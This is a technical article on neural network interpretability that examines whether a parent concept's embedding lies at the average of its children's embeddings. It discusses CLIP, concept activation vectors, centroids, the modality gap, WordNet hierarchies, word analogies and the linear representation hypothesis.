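# Whether a Parent Concept's Embedding Lies Between Those of Its Children in Neural Networks

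## Concepts as points in embedding space

An artificial neural network converts an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers, or vector, called the input's embedding. Training tends to give similar inputs similar embeddings, so photographs of trucks end up in one region of the embedding space (the space of possible vectors) and photographs of boats in another. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute internally, often represent a whole concept, such as "truck", with a single vector called a concept embedding.

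Trucks and boats are both vehicles, so if "truck" and "boat" each have a point in embedding space, the more general concept "vehicle" should have one too. A common working assumption is that this point lies somewhere in the middle of the points for specific kinds of vehicle. Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, named this assumption "embedding interpolatability" and used it to extract concept hierarchies from vision-language models, which place images and texts in a single embedding space. Whether the assumption holds depends on how one finds the points and what one means by "the middle", and there are several options for both.

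### From an input to a vector

An encoder is the part of a network that produces embeddings. An image encoder passes the brightness values of the pixels through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by weights learned in training, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The last layer outputs a list of fixed length, for instance 512 numbers. A text encoder first splits a text into words and word pieces, looks up a vector for each, and combines these vectors over many layers into one that summarises the text. A single coordinate rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, and the useful information is in an embedding's position relative to others.

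The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v is (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), where u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖u‖ is the length of u. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Doubling the length of u doesn't change it. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine, which is 0.04 in this example. Many models rescale every embedding to length one, which puts them all on the surface of a sphere. The squared straight-line distance between two of these embeddings is 2(1 − cos), so ranking embeddings by their distance from a given one produces the same order with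 either measure.

Even unrelated inputs have embeddings with a cosine well above zero. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, took 5,000 images and their captions and compared all pairs of embeddings within each encoder. The average cosine was 0.47 for the image encoder of the vision-language model CLIP and 0.51 for its text encoder, and no pair had a negative cosine. The embeddings lie in a narrow cone around a shared direction, so a parent concept whose cosine to its child is 0.5 may be no closer to it than an unrelated concept is. One remedy is to remove the shared part before comparing concepts. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) does this by subtracting the mean vector of 100 baseline words.

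### Classifying by the nearest name

Nine of the 13 models that Schwalbe and colleagues examined are versions of CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors of the same length. In each training step, the encoders embed a batch of 32,768 pairs. Their weights are then adjusted to raise the cosine between each image's vector and that of its own text, and to lower the cosine between the image's vector and those of all the other texts in the batch.

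A model trained this way can sort images into classes without seeing any labelled examples of them, so the method is called zero-shot classification. The user writes down the class names, the text encoder embeds them, and the model assigns the image to the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine with the image's embedding. To get probabilities, CLIP divides the cosines by a small number (0.01 in the final model), exponentiates them and rescales them to sum to one. This turns small differences in cosine into large differences in probability. For example, if a photograph had a cosine of 0.28 with "truck", 0.25 with "car" and 0.21 with "boat", the probabilities would be roughly 95%, 5% and 0.1%. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, the best version of CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching a well-known earlier network that had trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million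 labelled images.

### Three ways to get one vector for a concept

The simplest way to represent a concept as a point is to embed examples of it and average the vectors. The result is the centroid of the examples. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) lists centroids, under the name "mean prototypes", as one standard method for supervised concept extraction. Because a centroid is the average position of the examples, it includes whatever they have in common with everything else in the cone.

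The second method trains a classifier. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collected images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. They recorded the network's internal values, called activations, at one chosen layer for both sets, then trained a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations and draws a flat boundary where the sum crosses a threshold. The weights form a vector that is perpendicular to the boundary and points toward the concept's side. Kim and colleagues called this vector a concept activation vector (CAV). A CAV is specific to one layer and, unlike a centroid, gives only a direction.

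A CAV also depends on the counterexamples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points to two sources of randomness, the sample of counterexample images and the training of the classifier. *α-TCAV* (2026) treats the CAV as a random vector. Kim and colleagues typically trained 500 CAVs per concept and discarded concepts whose results were unstable.

The choice of negative examples can prevent the average of the children's vectors from representing the parent. Kim and colleagues suggested using sibling concepts as negatives to draw fine distinctions, such as dots and meshes as the negatives for stripes. Suppose the siblings are truck, boat and car and, for simplicity, each concept's vector is its own centroid minus the average of the other two centroids. Each centroid then enters the sum of the three vectors once with weight 1 and twice with weight −½, so the sum is exactly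 zero. The subtraction removes whatever all vehicles share, so the average of the three vectors is also zero and cannot represent the parent concept, vehicle.

The third recipe is to embed the concept's name with the text encoder, as in zero-shot classification. It needs no images, but it is sensitive to wording. Radford and colleagues noted that ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds, which the word "crane" alone does not distinguish. Writing "A photo of a" before the label raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different phrasings added another 3.5. A concept's text embedding in CLIP is therefore often a centroid too, computed from sentences instead of images.

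(The phrase "concept embedding" has a further use that plays no part here. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, use it for vectors that a specially built classifier computes afresh for each input, one per concept.)

### The three vectors can disagree

A linear classifier's weights point in the direction that best separates two groups, which may not be the direction from one group's average to the other's. Suppose the concept raises the first coordinate by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the difference between the group averages is (1, 0). Suppose also that within each group, both coordinates vary equally from image to image and have a correlation of 0.8. If both groups are normally distributed, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels noise in the first. These weights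 point 39 degrees away from the direction of the concept.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found this divergence in real networks. They added artificial concepts to images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and estimated each concept's true direction by comparing activations with and without it. In every convolutional layer of the network they measured, the difference between the two group averages aligned better with that direction than the classifier weights did, while the classifier weights separated the groups better. The first result is less surprising than it sounds, because their estimate of the true direction is itself similar to a difference of averages, but the findings do show that the two methods serve different purposes. *FastCAV* (2025) uses no classifier and takes the direction from the overall average to the concept's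 average.

A stricter test is to edit the network's internal values and see whether its output changes to match. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, did this for six colours in three models, Qwen, InternVL and Gemma. To change red to blue, for example, they removed the part of each activation that lay along the "red" vector, added the same amount along the "blue" vector, and asked the model what colour the object was. When the vectors were centroids (minus the overall average), the models reported the new colour in 84.7% to 95.7% of 300 attempts. When the vectors were the weights of a trained classifier, the rate was 3.7% on Qwen and Gemma and 61.1% on InternVL. Some of this gap may come from the data, since the classifiers were trained on scenes with many objects and the centroids came from images with only one.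 For combinations such as "red square", however, a regularised version of the classifier did better than the centroid on InternVL.

Two very different vectors can also have similar effects on a network. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a difference of averages with the direction of greatest variation for the same trait in language models. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the vectors' effects on the models' behaviour differed little. Successfully editing a network with a vector is therefore weak evidence that the vector marks the only place where the concept lies.

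Liang and colleagues found that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap. The centres of the two regions lie 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius one. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) still finds the gap in two versions of CLIP and in another model, FLAVA, where even an image and its matching text lie far apart. Zero-shot classification still works because it only picks the text nearest to an image, and all the texts are about equally far away. But the gap can distort a test of whether "vehicle" lies between "truck" and "boat", so the three embeddings should at least be all from images or all from text.

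### Concept trees

"Truck" and "vehicle" are linked by the is-a relation, because every truck is a vehicle. A concept P is a parent of a concept C if every instance of C is also an instance of P. The relation goes only one way, since many vehicles are not trucks. It also differs from the part-whole relation, since a wheel is part of a truck but not a kind of truck.

A concept tree links each concept to its parent. In a small tree, "vehicle" might be the parent of "truck", "boat" and "car". These three are leaves, meaning that they have no children in this tree. Adding "fire engine" below "truck" would make "truck" a parent, so it would no longer be a leaf. Is-a relations are transitive, so if a fire engine is a truck and a truck is a vehicle, a fire engine is also a vehicle.

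For larger trees, researchers usually use WordNet, a lexical database from Princeton University. It groups English words with the same meaning into about 120,000 sets and links each noun set to more general and more specific ones. The relevant link here is to the more general set, called the hypernym. These links are based on what words mean, not on what things look like. A network trained on photographs may reasonably place a bird near an aeroplane because they look alike, but this would be an error when judged against WordNet.

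### What "between" can mean

We can picture concepts as pins on a cork board, with "truck" at (0, 0), "boat" at (6, 0) and "car" at (0, 3). A fourth pin stands for "vehicle". There are three ways to define whether it lies between the others.

The strictest definition of "between" uses only two children and requires the parent to lie on the line segment connecting them. For "truck" and "boat", this segment consists of the weighted averages (1 − t) · truck + t · boat, with t running from 0 to 1.

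With more than two children, the thread becomes a rubber band around all the pins. The band and everything inside it form the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the pins with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Any point on a thread between two pins is also in the hull.

The loosest condition is that the parent be close to the plain average of its children, which here is (2, 1). A parent can meet this condition and still lie outside the hull, as a pin half a unit above the board at (2, 1) would. A point in the hull can also be far from the average, such as the corner at "boat", which is more than four units away.

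In a real embedding space, a parent concept's vector usually lies outside the convex hull of its children's vectors. Three children span a triangle, whether the space has three dimensions or 512, and ten children span a shape of at most nine dimensions. A parent vector that comes from its own examples or its own name can miss that shape in hundreds of other directions. The modality gap adds a further obstacle. If a flat boundary separates text embeddings from image embeddings, the hull of any set of images stays on the image side, so no text embedding of "vehicle" can fall inside it. Rescaling vectors to length one adds a smaller complication, because the average of two different points on a sphere lies inside the sphere. For example, two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.5 have an average of length 0.87. Rescaling that average to length one moves it off the line segment between the two children,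 though its cosine with each child remains 0.87.

For the most part, only the loosest version of the claim, that a parent's embedding is close to the average of its children's, can be tested. This closeness has to be compared with that of other concepts, because when embeddings lie in a narrow cone, even unrelated concepts can have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. A useful test is whether "vehicle" is closer to the average of "truck", "boat" and "car" than "animal" or "furniture" is.

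If parents do pass tests like this, a model's hierarchy is easy to recover. In outline, Schwalbe and colleagues start with the centroids of the leaf concepts, replace the two most similar with their average as the parent, and repeat until one point remains. They then name each new point after the closest WordNet entry. The method requires no labelled examples of any parent. It could reveal groupings that a user would want to know about, such as "man" and "woman" being grouped by hair rather than under "person". If parents lie elsewhere, the procedure still outputs a complete tree with a name at every node, so detecting the error requires evidence from outside the tree.

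## What the interpolatability assumption claims

Schwalbe and colleagues state two assumptions, derive an equation from them, and add a remark about the region a parent concept occupies. Together these contain three different claims about where a parent lies. A network could satisfy one claim and violate the other two, so it matters which claim a piece of evidence supports.

### The two assumptions

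Assumption 1, "concept embeddability", is that a single point e(C) in the embedding space can represent a visual concept C. Assumption 2, "embedding interpolatability", compares three concepts at a time. A concept C is more similar to C′ than to C″ if and only if

d(e(C), e(C′)) ≤ d(e(C), e(C″)),

where d is cosine distance. So if trucks are more similar to cars than to boats, e(truck) must be at least as close to e(car) as to e(boat), and the inference must also work in reverse. Because the inequality allows ties, "more similar" has to mean "at least as similar" here. Otherwise, two concepts at the same distance from C would each be more similar to it than the other.

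Assumption 2 is purely a claim about similarity and, despite its name, does not mention parents or points between concepts. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024), extracted hierarchies from CLIP by much the same method and listed four assumptions. One was "semantic interpolatability", which holds that any vector close to or between two concept embeddings lies within a small distance of some concept's embedding. The paper called this "very strong" and "by no means guaranteed". A separate assumption was that subconcepts lie concentrically around their parent, so that the parent is approximately their mean. The paper said that this does not generally hold but had so far been a viable simplification. In the 2026 paper, Schwalbe and colleagues instead present the averaging of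 subconcepts as a consequence of Assumption 2.

The similarity claim also became stronger between the two papers. Keser and colleagues stated only that if C is more similar to C′ than to C″, then its embedding is at least as close to that of C′ as to that of C″. A network that gave every concept the same embedding would satisfy this condition, since all the distances would be zero. The later version is two-way, so equal distances also imply equal similarity, which rules out such a network.

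Both versions need a standard of similarity from outside the network, because Assumption 2 is true by definition if "similar" means "close in the embedding space". If it means similar according to people or to a human-made taxonomy, the assumption can fail. Schwalbe and colleagues themselves note that embeddings can separate classes accurately and still violate human expectations. Cosine distance also makes similarity symmetric, so "truck" is as far from "vehicle" as "vehicle" is from "truck". Keser and colleagues openly accepted this when they chose a geometric model of similarity over psychological ones.

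The support for Assumption 1 is weaker than it looks. Schwalbe and colleagues cite *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) as confirmation that a single vector is usually a good approximation of a concept. That study trained a separate vector for each image to distinguish the concept from its background, then examined how these vectors were distributed in six vision networks. The vectors for "car" formed separate groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars, and those for "bus" overlapped with those for "truck". Mikriukov and colleagues concluded that representing a concept with one vector frequently fails. A single vector may still be good enough for finding cars in images, but if a concept's examples form several clusters, their average can fall where there are few examples or none.

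### From similarity to averages

To get from similarity to parents, Schwalbe and colleagues argue that a parent is the concept most similar to all instances of its children at once. A network that encodes similarity as distance should therefore place the parent close to all of its children, which leads to their equation (1):

e(P) ≈ mean of e(C) over all children C of P.

This is the averaging claim. They call it a "direct consequence" of Assumption 2, but it needs at least two further premises.

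One assumption is that the parent is the concept most similar to its children. The is-a relation doesn't guarantee this, because it concerns which instances belong to a concept, not how similar concepts are. All cats and dogs are mammals, but the concept most similar to both might be "pet". They are also animals and physical objects, so the is-a relation alone doesn't single out one parent.

The other premise is that being similar to all the children puts the parent at their mean. An ordering of distances can't establish this. Take the cork board again, with "truck" at (0, 0) and "boat" at (6, 0). Put "vehicle" at their midpoint, (3, 0), and "furniture" far away at (3, 20). Now move "vehicle" up to (3, 4). Its distance to each child grows from 3 to 5, yet all the comparisons come out as before:

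- "Truck" and "boat" are still closer to "vehicle" than to each other, and "furniture" is still the farthest from both.
- "Vehicle" is still equally far from its two children and farther from "furniture".
- "Furniture" is still closer to "vehicle" than to "truck" or "boat".

Assumption 2 holds in both positions or in neither, even though "vehicle" is well outside the segment between its children in the new position. The same can happen with cosine distance. If two children's unit vectors are 60 degrees apart, the parent's vector can tilt up to 54 degrees from their mean, perpendicular to the plane they span, and still be closer to each child than the children are to each other.

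Adding concepts adds comparisons, which further restrict where the parent can lie. Whether they push it toward the mean depends on the similarity judgements. Suppose people judge cars to be more similar than boats to vehicles in general. Assumption 2 then requires "vehicle" to be closer to "car" than to "boat", so a parent at equal distances from both, such as one at their midpoint, would violate it.

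Equation (1) also depends on which children are in the tree. CIFAR-10, one of the image datasets that Schwalbe and colleagues used, has four vehicle classes: airplane, automobile, ship and truck. Adding a bicycle class would shift the mean, but the concept "vehicle" would stay the same.

### What the mean optimises

Schwalbe and colleagues also give a geometric reason for choosing the mean. They write that a good parent embedding should "minimize the distances to all of its children equally", and that the mean of the children does this for vectors of length one. This criterion requires the distances to be both small and equal. The mean always makes them small in one sense, but it makes them equal only in special cases.

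Let u₁, …, uₙ be the children's embeddings, all of length one, and let m be a candidate parent, also of length one. The cosine between two unit vectors is their dot product, so the sum of the parent's cosines with its children is

m · u₁ + … + m · uₙ = m · s, where s = u₁ + … + uₙ.

Since m has length one, m · s equals ‖s‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between m and s. This is largest when m points in the same direction as s, so the best candidate is s / ‖s‖, the mean rescaled to length one, or normalised mean. Its cosines add up to ‖s‖, so the sum of its cosine distances is n − ‖s‖, the smallest possible. If the children cancel out, s is zero and all candidates are equally good. Spherical k-means, a method for clustering unit vectors, relies on the same result. *Accelerating Spherical k-Means* (2021) computes each cluster's centre by adding up its members and scaling the sum to length one.

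The normalised mean is equally distant from all the children only if each child has the same total cosine similarity to its siblings. This is because the cosine between the normalised mean and a child uᵢ is (uᵢ · s) / ‖s‖, and uᵢ · s is 1 plus the sum of that child's cosines with its siblings. Two children always meet this condition, since each has only the other as a sibling. Three children meet it only if all three pairs have the same cosine.

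Suppose "truck", "car" and "boat" are unit vectors in a plane, at 0, 20 and 100 degrees. The table compares three candidate vectors for "vehicle".

| Direction of "vehicle" | Cosine with "truck" | Cosine with "car" | Cosine with "boat" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37° (normalised mean) | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 2.21 |
| 50° (smallest worst distance) | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 2.15 |
| 55° (merging in pairs) | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 2.10 |

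The normalised mean has the highest sum, but it is closer to the two road vehicles and has a cosine distance of 0.55 from "boat". "Vehicle" would have to be at 50 degrees, halfway between the two outermost children, to minimise its distance from the farthest child. No direction in the plane is equally far from all three. Equal distance alone would be a poor goal anyway, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions, any vector at right angles to all the children is equally far from them.

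Schwalbe and colleagues build binary trees, so each parent has exactly two children and is equally far from both, though this equal distance applies only to direct children. In the example, their procedure first merges "truck" and "car" into a parent at 10 degrees, then merges that parent with "boat" to get a parent at 55 degrees, which gives "boat" as much weight as the other two combined. Keser and colleagues instead averaged all the leaves in a cluster, which puts the same parent at 37 degrees. The two results differ by 18 degrees, so anyone testing the averaging claim has to specify which average they use.

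Rescaling the mean to length one also moves it outside the children's convex hull. In the example, the normalised mean weights each child by about 0.45, for a total of 1.36 instead of 1. Its direction still lies between the children's directions, and cosine distance depends only on direction.

*Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) describes the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve for unit vectors, in which a vector's probability depends only on its angle to a central direction. Given independent draws from it, the central direction that makes the draws most probable is their normalised sum, unless that sum is zero. If a parent's children were independent draws scattered in this way around the parent, their normalised mean would therefore be the natural estimate of its direction. This is close to the concentric arrangement that Keser and colleagues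 assumed separately. Assumption 2 doesn't imply it, and a list of classes is rarely a random sample. For example, two of the four vehicle classes in CIFAR-10 are road vehicles because the dataset's makers chose them.

### From a point to a region

Schwalbe and colleagues explain that, assuming interpolatability, a parent "covers the area between its children". They say this when discussing tree traversal, a way of classifying images. The classifier compares an image's embedding with those of the root's children, moves to the closest child, and repeats this until it reaches a leaf. Suppose a dataset has many animals and few vehicles, and the leaf closest to a photograph of a coach is "horse". The photograph may still be closer to "vehicle" than to "animal", in which case tree traversal correctly puts it among the vehicles.

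This coverage claim is about a whole region, while the averaging claim is about one point. It is also stronger than the definition of a parent requires. Since all trucks and all boats are vehicles, the region for "vehicle" has to include both clusters of examples, but it could consist of two separate parts. The gap between them might contain images of something else or no images at all.

Even if "vehicle" is the average of "truck" and "boat", and so lies exactly halfway between them, a point a quarter of the way along may not belong to "vehicle". Under the older assumption of semantic interpolatability, a point in between is close to some concept, but that concept need not be the parent. In one tree that Schwalbe and colleagues extracted, "bird" and "deer" have a parent named "avifaunal", which refers to the bird life of a region and so fits only "bird".

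In tree traversal, a parent's region also depends on its siblings. If the root has two children, "vehicle" and "animal", the region for "vehicle" consists of all embeddings closer to it than to "animal". The boundary is flat, so if all of a parent's children are on its side, everything between them is too, but a child can be on the wrong side. For the three vehicles in the table, "vehicle" is at 37 degrees and "boat" is at 100 degrees. If "animal" is at 150 degrees, "boat" is 63 degrees from its own parent and 50 degrees from "animal", so it falls outside its parent's region. An image with the same embedding as "boat" would go to "animal" in the first step.

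Here, a tree built by clustering would replace this error with a different one. It would group "boat" with the animals from the start, because "boat" is closer to "animal" than to the merged pair of "truck" and "car". Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge that traversal can take the wrong branch when a leaf is near the edge of its parent's region. They list scattered or overlapping concepts and sibling clusters of unequal width among the possible causes of lost accuracy.

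### Why an averaged parent cannot test the claim

A parent embedding computed with equation (1) always lies between those of its children, because the average of any set of vectors lies between them. The average of "truck", "teaspoon" and "Tuesday", for example, lies between the three, though they share no interesting parent concept. The distance between such a parent and its children therefore measures only how tightly the children cluster, not where the general concept lies in the network's embedding space.

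The same problem can arise when the parent has examples of its own. Suppose a researcher pools 600 photographs of trucks and 300 of boats, labels them all "vehicle" and averages their embeddings. The result is

(600 · truck + 300 · boat) / 900 = ⅔ · truck + ⅓ · boat,

where "truck" and "boat" stand for the centroids of their photographs. The centroid for "vehicle" lies exactly on the segment between the two, at a point that depends on how many photographs of each there are. New photographs of trucks and boats would only add some sampling noise. Photographs of other vehicles, such as bicycles, could pull the centroid off the segment, but that might only mean that the list of children was incomplete.

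This can easily affect how a result is interpreted. In *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026) represented each ImageNet class by the average of its CLIP image embeddings and each more general WordNet concept by the average of its children. They then computed the cosine between each parent and its children's offsets (the child's vector minus the parent's). These cosines were close to zero, while those of random pairings were significantly higher. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that offsets are at right angles to the parent in CLIP, a property known from work on language models.

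Averaging produces much of this pattern by itself. If p is the mean of the children, the offsets sum to zero, and so do their dot products with p. For two children of equal length, each dot product is exactly zero:

(c₁ − p) · p = ¼ (c₁ − c₂) · (c₁ + c₂) = ¼ (‖c₁‖² − ‖c₂‖²) = 0.

Two random vectors of equal length would pass this test just as well as "truck" and "boat" do. The random pairings are not a suitable control, because there is no reason for a concept left out of the average to show the pattern. A better control would be to average randomly chosen classes and measure their offsets in the same way.

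The result is still somewhat informative, because with three or more children, individual offsets can be far from perpendicular to the mean. For the vectors at 0, 20 and 100 degrees, the offsets' cosines with the plain mean are 0.10, 0.60 and −0.30. Values near zero throughout ImageNet suggest that siblings are spread fairly evenly around their average, which is a finding about the children. The circularity also doesn't count against averaging as a design choice. Nguyen and colleagues use the offsets to find chains of concepts in an image, such as animal, mammal and cat, and that method can work no matter where CLIP itself places "mammal".

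Testing the averaging claim requires a parent vector that doesn't come from the children's vectors. There are three main sources:

- **The parent's name.** The text encoder can embed "vehicle" without any information about which children are in the tree. The children's vectors should then come from their names as well, to avoid the modality gap.
- **A trained classifier.** A classifier can learn to separate vehicles from everything else without averaging the children. Mikriukov and colleagues warn that even the mean of their single-image vectors should not be expected to equal the best vector for the whole dataset.
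- **An intervention.** Adding a candidate vector to the network's activations should make the network treat an object as a vehicle without settling which kind. Success would still be only weak evidence of the parent's position.

Even with an independent vector, a high cosine is weak evidence, because when embeddings lie in a narrow cone, averaging several of them tends to give a vector closer to all the others. Suppose any two concepts have a cosine of 0.5. The normalised mean of any three then has a cosine of 1.5 / √6 ≈ 0.61 with every other concept, and the mean of any ten has a cosine of 0.67. Averaging reduces what is specific to each concept and keeps the direction they share. "Furniture" would thus be closer to the mean of "truck", "car" and "boat" than to any of the three, which is the same result one would expect for "vehicle".

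Schwalbe and colleagues' naming step comes close to a fair test because it compares each averaged parent with the embeddings of many WordNet entries, which don't depend on the average. If "vehicle" were the closest entry to the mean of several vehicle embeddings, this would support the averaging claim. But the procedure assigns a different entry to each parent and minimizes the total distance across all the matches, so a parent doesn't always get its closest entry.

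## Whether concepts combine linearly

According to the averaging claim, a parent concept's vector is the average of its children's vectors, which is one kind of weighted sum. Schwalbe and colleagues write that earlier work confirmed interpolatability empirically. They cite Mikolov and colleagues (2013) for language, and Fong and Vedaldi's *Net2Vec* (2018), ACE by Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) and ECLAD by Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2024) for vision. These works show that people can make sense of some sums and clusters of a network's vectors, but none compared a parent's vector with the average of its children's.

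### Word analogies

Models such as word2vec give each word one vector, based on which words occur near which others in a large body of text. Mikolov and colleagues found that the differences between these vectors are often meaningful. In the best-known example, king − man + woman gives a point close to "queen". The four vectors form a rough parallelogram, in which the step from "man" to "king" is about the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* that Mikolov and colleagues' test set contains 19,544 analogies in 13 families, including plurals ("hand" is to "hands" as "rat" is to "rats"), superlatives, and countries with their nationalities.

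These relations don't link a kind to a more general kind; "hands", for example, is not the parent of "hand". And even if "truck", "trucks", "boat" and "boats" formed a perfect parallelogram, "vehicle" could lie anywhere in the space.

The is-a relation can't follow the same pattern. If the step from child to parent were always the same vector g, then truck + g = vehicle and boat + g = vehicle, so "truck" and "boat" would have the same embedding. If a parent is the average of its two children, the steps from the children to the parent point in opposite directions. So if the analogy "truck is to vehicle as dog is to animal" held exactly for every child, that would be evidence against averaging.

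The analogy test has its own problems, because the usual scoring rule excludes the three query words from the possible answers. Suppose the step from "man" to "woman" has length 0.5. Adding it to "king" gives a predicted point 0.5 away from "king". If "queen" is 0.6 away from that point, "king" is nearer, and "queen" can win only because the rule excludes "king". Linzen (2016) showed that this is common, and that in some families of analogies one can score well by ignoring the first two words and returning the nearest neighbour of the third. Rogers and colleagues (2017) likewise found that the method's success depends on how similar the answer's vector is to those of the query words. Part of a high score therefore reflects only that related words are neighbours, which is the similarity claim.

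Later theoretical work supports the parallelogram more than the test for it. *Analogies Explained* (2019) proves that analogies produce approximate parallelograms in word2vec-type embeddings and identifies the error terms. The proof relies on paraphrase. A word's vector approximates the sum of several others when the word can stand in for them together, as "king" can for "royal" and "man". Korchinski and colleagues score analogies with a formula that picks the nearest word from the whole vocabulary, without excluding the query words. They also note an earlier finding that the pattern survives when all the word pairs that exemplify the relation are removed from the text. So there is good reason to think the parallelograms are real, at least for some relations.

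### Sums of visual concepts

Net2Vec is about convolutional networks, whose layers consist of filters that each respond to a particular pattern wherever it appears in an image. Fong and Vedaldi asked whether a single filter can represent a concept or whether it takes a combination of filters. They used more than 60,000 images labelled for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For 682 of these concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels. For each of the 682, they mapped where every filter's activation was in its top 0.5% and learned one weight per filter, so that the weighted sum of these maps predicted which pixels show the concept. These weights are the concept's vector.

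Combinations of filters did better than single filters on average, by a factor of up to four for some colours. In the last convolutional layer of the network AlexNet, marking pixels worked best with eight filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. These results support representing a concept by a vector instead of a single unit.

People cite Net2Vec for sums such as tree ≈ wood + green. Wood and green are a tree's material and colour, not kinds of tree, so the sum doesn't show that a parent lies between its children. It is also a sum of classifier weights, which need not point toward the average of a concept's examples. Adding two sets of weights adds their scores, so "wood + green" scores highest where the image looks both wooden and green. Trees would therefore score highly wherever the centroid of the tree images lies.

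ACE and ECLAD find concepts without labels. ACE cuts the images of a class into segments, computes each segment's activations and groups them with k-means, so each group's vector is the average of its segments' activations. ECLAD clusters individual pixels, describing each one by its activations in several layers. People can often name the resulting groups, typically as parts, textures or backgrounds. This supports the similarity claim, since it means things with similar activations tend to look alike. But a wheel and a windscreen are parts of a car, not kinds of car, and neither method checks whether a more general concept lies between two groups.

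Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, tested whether vectors of this kind combine linearly. One of their datasets, CLEVR, has computer-generated images of single objects in three colours and three shapes. The others contain photographs of birds, labelled by colour and size, and statements, labelled by topic and truth. For each pair of concepts, such as "red" and "sphere", they computed the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and each concept's vector. They then trained a linear model to predict from these two numbers whether the image shows a red sphere. The table gives the models' average precision scores, where 1 is perfect.

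| Source of the vectors | CLEVR | Birds | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of labelled examples | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| ACE | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Stein and colleagues' own method | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Random vectors | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Averages of labelled examples combine best, and ACE's clusters are clearly worse on all three datasets. The method Stein and colleagues designed to find combinable concepts matches the labelled averages on the simple images but does no better than ACE on the other two datasets.

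These sums combine two parent concepts to get the child they share, rather than averaging children to get their parent. A red sphere, for example, is both a kind of red object and a kind of sphere. Both patterns can hold at once. If every combination of colour and shape has the same number of images, the centroid of all red objects is the average of the centroids for red spheres, red cubes and red cylinders, just as with the pooled photographs of trucks and boats.

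By the same arithmetic, the average of "red", "green" and "blue" is the centroid of all the images, and so is the average of "sphere", "cube" and "cylinder". A procedure that represents a parent by the average of its children would therefore assign the same vector to "colour" and "shape".

Stein and colleagues also report that, once they subtracted the overall average, CLIP's colour vectors were roughly at right angles to its shape vectors, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.19. The cosines between the colours themselves were −0.49, −0.49 and −0.52. The subtraction explains these negative values, because three vectors of equal length that sum to zero always have cosines of −0.5 with each other. It doesn't force colours to be at right angles to shapes, so that result is a finding about CLIP.

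### The linear representation hypothesis

Many researchers expect such sums to work because of the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split this hypothesis into two parts: that a network represents each concept, or feature, along a single line in its embedding space, and that an activation is the sum of a few features, each multiplied by how strongly it is present. An image of a red sphere would then have an activation close to a · red + b · sphere, where a and b are those strengths, plus terms for the background and the lighting.

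Neither part specifies where a parent lies relative to its children. If the activation for a truck contains a "vehicle" term and a "truck" term, the parent is a component of the child, an idea that Park and colleagues developed for language models. The parent would also lie near the average of its children if the terms specific to each child happened to cancel out.

Engels and colleagues dispute only the first part. They looked for features that need at least two dimensions and can't be split into two statistically independent features or two that never occur together. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and examined each group. In the language model GPT-2, the days of the week lay on a circle in calendar order, and so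 did the months and the years of the twentieth century. Their statistical tests ranked these three groups 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000.

A circle in the activations might not affect what the model does, so researchers tested two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 day questions and 143 month questions correctly. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 day questions and 10 month questions correctly.

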